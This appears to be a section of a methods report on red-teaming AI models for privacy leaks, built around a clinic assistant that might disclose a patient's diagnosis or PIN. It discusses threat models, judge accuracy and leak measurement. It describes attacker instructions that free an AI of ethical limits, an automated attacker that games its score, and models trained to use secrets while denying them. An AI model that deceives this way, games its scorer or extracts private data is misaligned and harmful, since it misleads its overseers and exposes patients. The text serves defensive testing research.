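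These rates are rough, because the two institutes got quite different results with the same models and tasks. On the tasks written in Singapore, for example, Model B was both correct and safe in 58.3% of the Singapore institute's runs and 35.0% of the Korean institute's. The simulated users also sometimes invented facts or began to behave like assistants.

Even so, a red team needs to know how often its target leaks to ordinary users. Suppose the clinic's assistant reveals a diagnosis in 6 of 100 honest booking calls and in 15 of 100 conversations with an attacker. The attack adds only nine percentage points, so reporting just the 15% would overstate the attacker's contribution. The comparison is especially useful after a person takes over, because people often succeed with ordinary questions. If honest callers get the same answer when they ask what a visit is for, the person found a leak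 but needed no special skill to cause it.

### What a person knows at takeover

A person who takes over from an AI may know things the AI did not. That knowledge can make the test more realistic or ruin it, depending on whom the attacker is supposed to represent.

A tester's knowledge of the secret is the hardest advantage to justify, since a real attacker who already had the diagnosis would rarely need to extract it. It also leads to bad evidence, because the tester may put the secret in the question. If the tester asks whether the patient should fast before her diabetes check and the assistant says yes, the assistant may just be going along with the question. The team can check by asking the same question about an illness she does not have. If the assistant agrees just as readily, its first answer did not disclose her diagnosis.

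Some insiders know part of a secret. A former receptionist might remember that a patient saw a specialist but not which one. A tester can play this role fairly if the team writes down in advance what the receptionist remembers and gives the tester only that information.

Letting testers see the target's instructions is easier to justify, because former employees and contractors may have read them and outsiders can often extract them. The same applies to telling testers how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once attackers learn about it. Testing with this knowledge is a sound way to look for weaknesses, but the success rate does not apply to a stranger who calls the clinic unprepared.

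A human attacker's most realistic advantage is often knowing facts from outside the conversation. The people who most want to know someone's diagnosis may well be relatives, colleagues or former partners, and many of them know the patient's birthday. An AI attacker that starts with only the clinic's phone number represents them poorly. But the person who takes over from the AI should not use facts that only a tester could have, such as the test patient's details from the team's planning document.

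When the person knows more than the AI, the threat model changes in the middle of the conversation. The team should record both versions:

| | AI attacker, messages 1 to 4 | Person, from message 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis and PIN | Unknown | Unknown |
| The assistant's instructions | Unknown | Has read them |
| The filter on replies | Unknown | Knows that it blocks the PIN |
| Outside facts | The patient's name | Her name and date of birth |
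| What the attacker receives | Text replies | Text replies |
| Permitted conduct | May pose as staff | May not pose as a real person |

A leak after the takeover counts under the combined threat model, which includes everything that either attacker knew or could do. It should not go into the success rate for uninformed strangers. The log should show which message first used each extra fact, because the person may have known the birthday but never needed it.

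Human testers with better information can easily seem more talented. Li and colleagues' human testers worked under a broader threat model than the programs did, so their lead is hard to interpret. A hybrid team can avoid this problem by giving a copy of the AI attacker the same briefing as the person and letting it continue from the same point. If the copy then gets the diagnosis as often as the person does, the person's advantage came from the briefing.

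### What the instructions permit

Attackers also differ in what they are allowed to do. Automatic checks enforced GPT-Red's rules, but human attackers usually have only written instructions.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, reviews the instructions behind 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Instructions for people usually start with a goal and often say what not to do. One cybersecurity exercise told testers to document whether they could carry out destructive actions, but not to carry them out. Instructions for AI attackers usually start by assigning a role, and many tell the AI that no law or ethical standard binds it. Feffer and colleagues think that people need boundaries to take part responsibly, while an AI may need permission to ignore them because its safety training would otherwise interfere.

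The contrast is at most a tendency, since the paper's own classification lists only four manual exercises that restricted the testers' methods and at least 16 that did not.

Human and AI attackers also tend to get different feedback and limits. Many automated methods give the AI a score after each attempt, whereas a person's work is more often judged afterwards. People may have between 30 minutes and two weeks, while one common automated method stops after 20 queries. When one attacker takes over from the other, the feedback and limits can change along with who writes the messages.

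To find out how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real human exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each version. Sending these to five target models produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results:

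| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The level of detail is the only feature in the table that the researchers varied deliberately. Its effect was small and depended on the target. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five targets, complied with 13.9% of attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general, but about 5% when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a grave harm triggers refusals.

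The larger difference, for examples, is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples and anything else those two have in common could explain it. The same is true of definitions. But the pattern held when a stronger, unnamed model wrote the attacks.

The experiment measured harmful content rather than leaks and involved no human attackers, so it cannot show how people respond to instructions. The researchers also did not test the rules of conduct separately from the original instructions that contained them, which is the comparison that matters most for a takeover. As a result, nobody knows how much of the gap between an unrestricted AI and a restricted person comes from the rules.

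Feffer and colleagues make a good case that instructions determine what a test can find. They argue that an exercise cannot rule out harms its testers were never asked to look for, and that a success rate means little without the instructions the testers received. An attacker told only to extract a woman's diagnosis has no reason to report that the assistant confirmed she is a patient. The instruction "Find out anything about her that a stranger should not know" would cover both disclosures.

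A hybrid team should therefore give the AI and the person the same goal and, as far as possible, the same rules. Impersonation makes this difficult. If the AI has already posed as a doctor, a person who is not allowed to impersonate anyone still benefits from the lie, because the assistant may keep treating them as a doctor. The team can let the person continue and count any leak as the result of an attack that allowed impersonation. If the threat model rules out impersonation, the person has to branch from a point in the conversation before the AI lied.

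## How a suspected leak is confirmed

A team has to decide which replies disclose something. The clinic's assistant might read out the whole PIN, give half of it, describe the diagnosis in other words, or make up an illness the patient does not have. Testers can compare a reply with a secret they planted or with known training text, or have a model or a person judge it. They can also check whether reading the transcript helps someone guess the secret.

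### Matching against a known text

An exact match with a planted secret is the best evidence of a leak. If the secret is a patient's six-digit PIN, a number the model made up would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, so a reply containing the PIN is enough to confirm a leak unless the attacker had already typed it.

Testers often count inexact matches as leaks. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained language models on made-up 16-character access codes and tried to extract them. Their rule deletes everything except letters and digits before looking for the code, so added spaces or hyphens don't prevent a match. It also tries to decode base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The rule would still miss a code that the model spelled backwards or encoded twice, and it does not count half a code as a leak.

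A diagnosis can get past a rule in more ways than a code can. The clinic's rule looks for the PIN and for the words "type 2 diabetes mellitus", so it would miss all of these:

| Kind of disclosure | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| Partial | The first three digits of the PIN |
| Paraphrased | "Her blood sugar condition" |
| Encoded | E11, the international classification code for type 2 diabetes |
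| Inferred | Free slots with the diabetes nurse |

Of 200 labelled outputs from AI agents in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), 100 disclosed useful sensitive content, and exact matching missed 12 of those 100. The share missed would vary with the secret, since there are few ways to paraphrase a random code.

*AgentLeak* (2026) uses three layers to detect leaks. The first searches for planted markers, the second searches for data in a recognisable format, such as card numbers and diagnosis codes, and the third uses a judging model to catch paraphrases. The second layer would catch a diagnosis code such as "E11", but a match does not show whether the code belongs to the patient. In calibration on English text, the judging model missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless outputs.

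To confirm that a reply contains memorised training text, testers measure how much of it overlaps with the original. Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* shows how to do this in PyRIT by setting a threshold, such as one half. A match is strong evidence of memorisation when the passage is long and unusual, but not when it is a short stock phrase that the model could have written anyway.

Feng and Stiller also measured how many leaks a limited search misses. For each secret, they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, and in 30 cases at least one prompt extracted the code. A tester who picked 256 of those prompts at random would have missed the leak in about 41% of these cases.

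### Measuring a partial leak

Suppose the assistant reveals three of the PIN's six digits. The number of possible PINs falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Information theory measures this drop in bits, and each bit halves the possibilities. If *N*₀ equally likely possibilities shrink to *N*₁, the leak in bits is

log₂(*N*₀ / *N*₁).

The whole PIN is worth about 20 bits, and three digits disclose about 10 of them.

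An attacker who learns half the bits can still have far less than half the chance of success. If the clinic allows three guesses, the caller's chance of getting in rises a thousandfold, but only from 0.0003% to 0.3%. With unlimited guesses, the caller would need at most 1,000.

Simpler measures can mislead. To guide their automated attackers, Feng and Stiller divided the length of the longest unbroken piece of the code in a reply by the length of the whole code. This is good enough to guide an attacker, but it is a poor estimate of how much has leaked. The first three digits of the PIN would score 3/6, while the first, third and fifth would score only 1/6, even though both leave 1,000 possibilities.

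Nobody can count the possible versions of a system prompt, so testers use looser scales to measure prompt leaks. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) has a judging model rate leaked instructions from 0 to 4, where 1 is a vague but meaningful hint. Other testers calculate how similar the reply is to the prompt. In one test of a defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, the scores for exact and substring matches never exceeded 0.02, but two similarity scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. A reply can score above zero just because it is on the same subject as the prompt, so it makes sense to use similarity scores only to choose replies for closer review.

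### Whether a reader can guess the secret

Inference is the hardest kind of disclosure to measure. To test for it, the team gives a reader everything the caller knows at the start and asks how likely each illness is. The reader then sees the transcript and answers again. If the estimated chance of diabetes rises from 10% to 80%, the transcript has disclosed log₂(80/10), or 3 bits, of the 3.3 bits needed for certainty.

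One confident reader may be wrong, so a better test uses many invented patients with different illnesses and compares how often readers guess the illness correctly with and without the transcript.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ran a comparison of this kind. They trained three sorts of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

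- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said the word.
- One followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.
- One answered questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. As a baseline, the auditor received only a question and the model's reply. The researchers gave it extra evidence from various techniques and measured how much its guesses improved.

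The most successful techniques relied on prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of a message and the model completes it. With this evidence, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender when the questions asked for the secret outright. Almost no technique worked on the secret word. Evidence from inside the model, such as the words it rated most likely partway through its computation, helped less but beat the baseline on the instruction and the gender.

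Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor the same kind of internal evidence from the original models, before the secret training. On ordinary questions this did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the auditor was learning about the secret and not just guessing better because it had more material to read. A clinic team could do the same by showing some readers transcripts about a different patient.

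The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prefilled opening. In preliminary tests on the user's gender, success rates ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% across ten openings, and half of the openings did about as well as chance.

These secrets were artificial, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have uncovered them through ordinary conversation. A caller to the clinic also cannot write the start of the assistant's reply or inspect its internals. But comparing guesses with a baseline works with any evidence, including a plain transcript.

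### Convincing false secrets

Language models sometimes invent what an attacker asks for. Feng and Stiller tested a judge that knew only the length and character set of their access codes. It flagged 11,400 of 26,854 outputs for containing a matching string. In 4,974 of these (44%), the code was wrong. Some of the wrong codes may have belonged to other made-up projects, since the models had learned several, but a tester who accepted any matching string would often have reported a leak of the requested code when there was none.

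An invented PIN is easy to check against the record, but an invented diagnosis is harder because it may be right by luck. If a tenth of a clinic's patients have type 2 diabetes, an assistant that always guesses that condition will be right for one patient in ten.

A team that can edit a patient's record can test a suspected leak by changing the record. If the team replaces the diagnosis with a rare illness and the assistant's answer changes to match, the assistant is disclosing the record. Outside testers cannot edit the record. They can repeat the question in new conversations, but getting the same answer does not confirm a leak, because a model may invent the same answer each time.

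### Why volume makes judging harder

Judging models can do very well on a narrow task. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) uses one that labels each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, an inference about the category of the secret, or no disclosure. The researchers fixed its threshold on human-labelled examples before seeing the later results. In an audited experiment with two models, it found 97.8% of the leaks from one and 94.9% from the other, and more than 97% of its alarms were correct.

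The share of correct alarms depends on how common leaks are, though, and in a large automated test they may be very rare. Suppose an AI attacker makes 10,000 attempts on the clinic's assistant and 50 of them leak. The judge catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless replies:

- It flags 45 of the 50 leaks.
- It also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless replies.

Only 45 of the 244 replies the judge flagged, or 18%, are real leaks. At two minutes each, a person would need about eight hours to check all 244. The other 9,756 replies contain five more leaks, and a random sample of 200 of those replies would miss all five about 90% of the time.

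Real judges make many errors of both kinds. *What Counts as Attack Success?* applied eight of them to the same 1,040 replies, of which human labels counted 48 as successful attacks. The replies concerned harmful content rather than leaks. Four of the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Successes found, of 48 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
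| Word matching | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation would give a success rate of 5.6%, fairly close to the 4.6% from the human labels, even though it missed most of the real successes. A plausible success rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge works. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies and disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. The best replies to send to a person are probably those on which two or three cheap judges disagree.

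The choice of judge can change which target looks weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Attackers that exploit the score

Nasr and colleagues trained an automated attacker to make a defended model print a chosen phrase, and let it write both the phrase and the text around it. The attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. Language models are known to do this, so the higher score gave no useful evidence about the defence.

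They also warn that judging models, like any other model, are vulnerable to attack, so an attacker can end up fooling the judge without achieving the goal. For their main results, they checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not exploited the scoring.

An attacker looking for leaks can fake one by putting the secret in its own message. If the clinic's AI attacker writes "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and the assistant repeats it, a rule that checks only the reply will record a leak. Feng and Stiller excluded 6,344 outputs from one automated attack method because its prompts had exposed secrets. In later searches, they rejected any prompt that contained the secret or something close to it.

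Automatic checks can also miss successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people settled appeals because the scoring program sometimes got the result wrong. Appeals are a sensible way to recover missed successes, but entrants have no reason to contest a success wrongly credited to them, so a red team that relies on appeals should also check a random sample of the recorded successes.

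### Combining rules with human review in PyRIT

According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), PyRIT's scoring began with simple string matching, such as looking for a password in the output. Microsoft then added judging models, which could handle more complex tests but sometimes flagged off-topic replies and missed harmful ones that came with polite disclaimers. The team has since collected several hundred human-labelled examples to measure the judges' accuracy.

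In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, which covers eight kinds of harm including privacy, the judges agree with the human labels between 74% and 85% of the time, but judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error. One judge counts every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack. It is 83% accurate and finds 96% of real successes, but 24% of the successes it reports are false. Another judge decides whether the attacker achieved the goal. It is 81% accurate and only 11% of the successes it reports are false, but it misses 30% of real successes.

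A false alarm can also hide a real leak. Song explains that PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as it receives a positive score, so if the judge wrongly reports success at the third message, the attacker never sends the fourth.

PyRIT can combine several judges by requiring all of them, a majority or any one of them to report success. In the example with 10,000 attempts, suppose the team adds a second judge of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first one's:

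| Rule | Real leaks flagged, of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Both must agree | About 40 | About 4 | 91% |
| Either is enough | About 50 | About 394 | 11% |

The improvement from requiring agreement would be smaller in practice, because the same replies tend to fool both judges.

The rules also have to suit the kind of failure. Roman Lutz, a Microsoft engineer who works on PyRIT, described a combined rule in *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an August 2025 episode of the Talk Python podcast. The rule counts a reply as a success only if the model did not refuse and another judge found violent content. A similar rule for leaks would miss some of them, because a target can refuse and leak in the same reply, as the clinic's assistant did when it mentioned the nurse.

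PyRIT can also score a whole conversation at once. This helps when an assistant gives away two digits of a PIN in each of three replies, none of which looks serious by itself.

Lutz argues that a score that is right 80% of the time is not useful, because someone still has to check everything by hand. For new or vague kinds of harm, he recommends that a person score the replies during the test. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring* likewise suggests manual scoring where automated scoring may be unreliable. For a large run, it seems better to let the program discard the obvious failures and have people judge the rest, along with a sample of the discards.

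### Who should judge a takeover

Human judges also make mistakes because they get tired, interpret vague rules differently, and see what they expect to see. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), most practitioners still considered human judgment more trustworthy than automated evaluation, but the field has no agreed standards for choosing reviewers or organising their work.

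The risk is greatest when the person who took over also decides whether the attack worked. They chose the conversation because it looked promising, they know what they hoped to hear, and they get credit for a confirmed leak. Suppose they report 8 leaks in 20 takeovers, but two of the leaks are vague hints that an outsider would reject. The success rate after a takeover should then be 30%, not 40%. If the AI's own conversations are judged by a strict rule, the comparison will favour the person even more.

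No one appears to have published a measurement of how often attackers misjudge their own attacks. The available figures measure agreement between independent judges, usually as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, kappa for whether an attack succeeded was 0.775 between human raters, 0.905 between human raters and a judging model, and 0.942 between two models. The higher figures for models do not show that models judge more accurately, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes.

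*SynChain* (2026) describes a more careful check. The researchers chose 100 agent runs at random, regardless of outcome, and hid the model's verdicts from the human reviewers. The reviewers and the model agreed on 96 runs. The model had marked the other four as successes but the reviewers had not, so the reported success rates were probably slightly too high.

A team that uses takeovers could organise its review in a similar way:

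1. Before the test, the team writes down what counts as a full, partial or failed disclosure.
2. Someone who did not take part in the attack removes the attackers' names and the point of takeover from the transcripts. They also mix in conversations that the judge scored as failures.
3. Two reviewers who have the patient's record judge each transcript separately, and the team publishes their rate of agreement.
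4. A third reviewer settles the disagreements.
5. The attacker then explains any leak that the reviewers missed. They may change their verdict, but the log keeps the original one.

The last step matters because the attacker may have noticed a real clue that is easy to overlook, such as the mention of the nurse.

Hiding the names may not be enough, since a person's messages often look different from an AI's. The team could show reviewers only the assistant's replies, but then the reviewers could not tell whether the assistant had disclosed the diagnosis or just repeated it from the question. As a compromise, reviewers could judge the replies alone first and then the full conversation, and the team could look closely at any verdict that changes.
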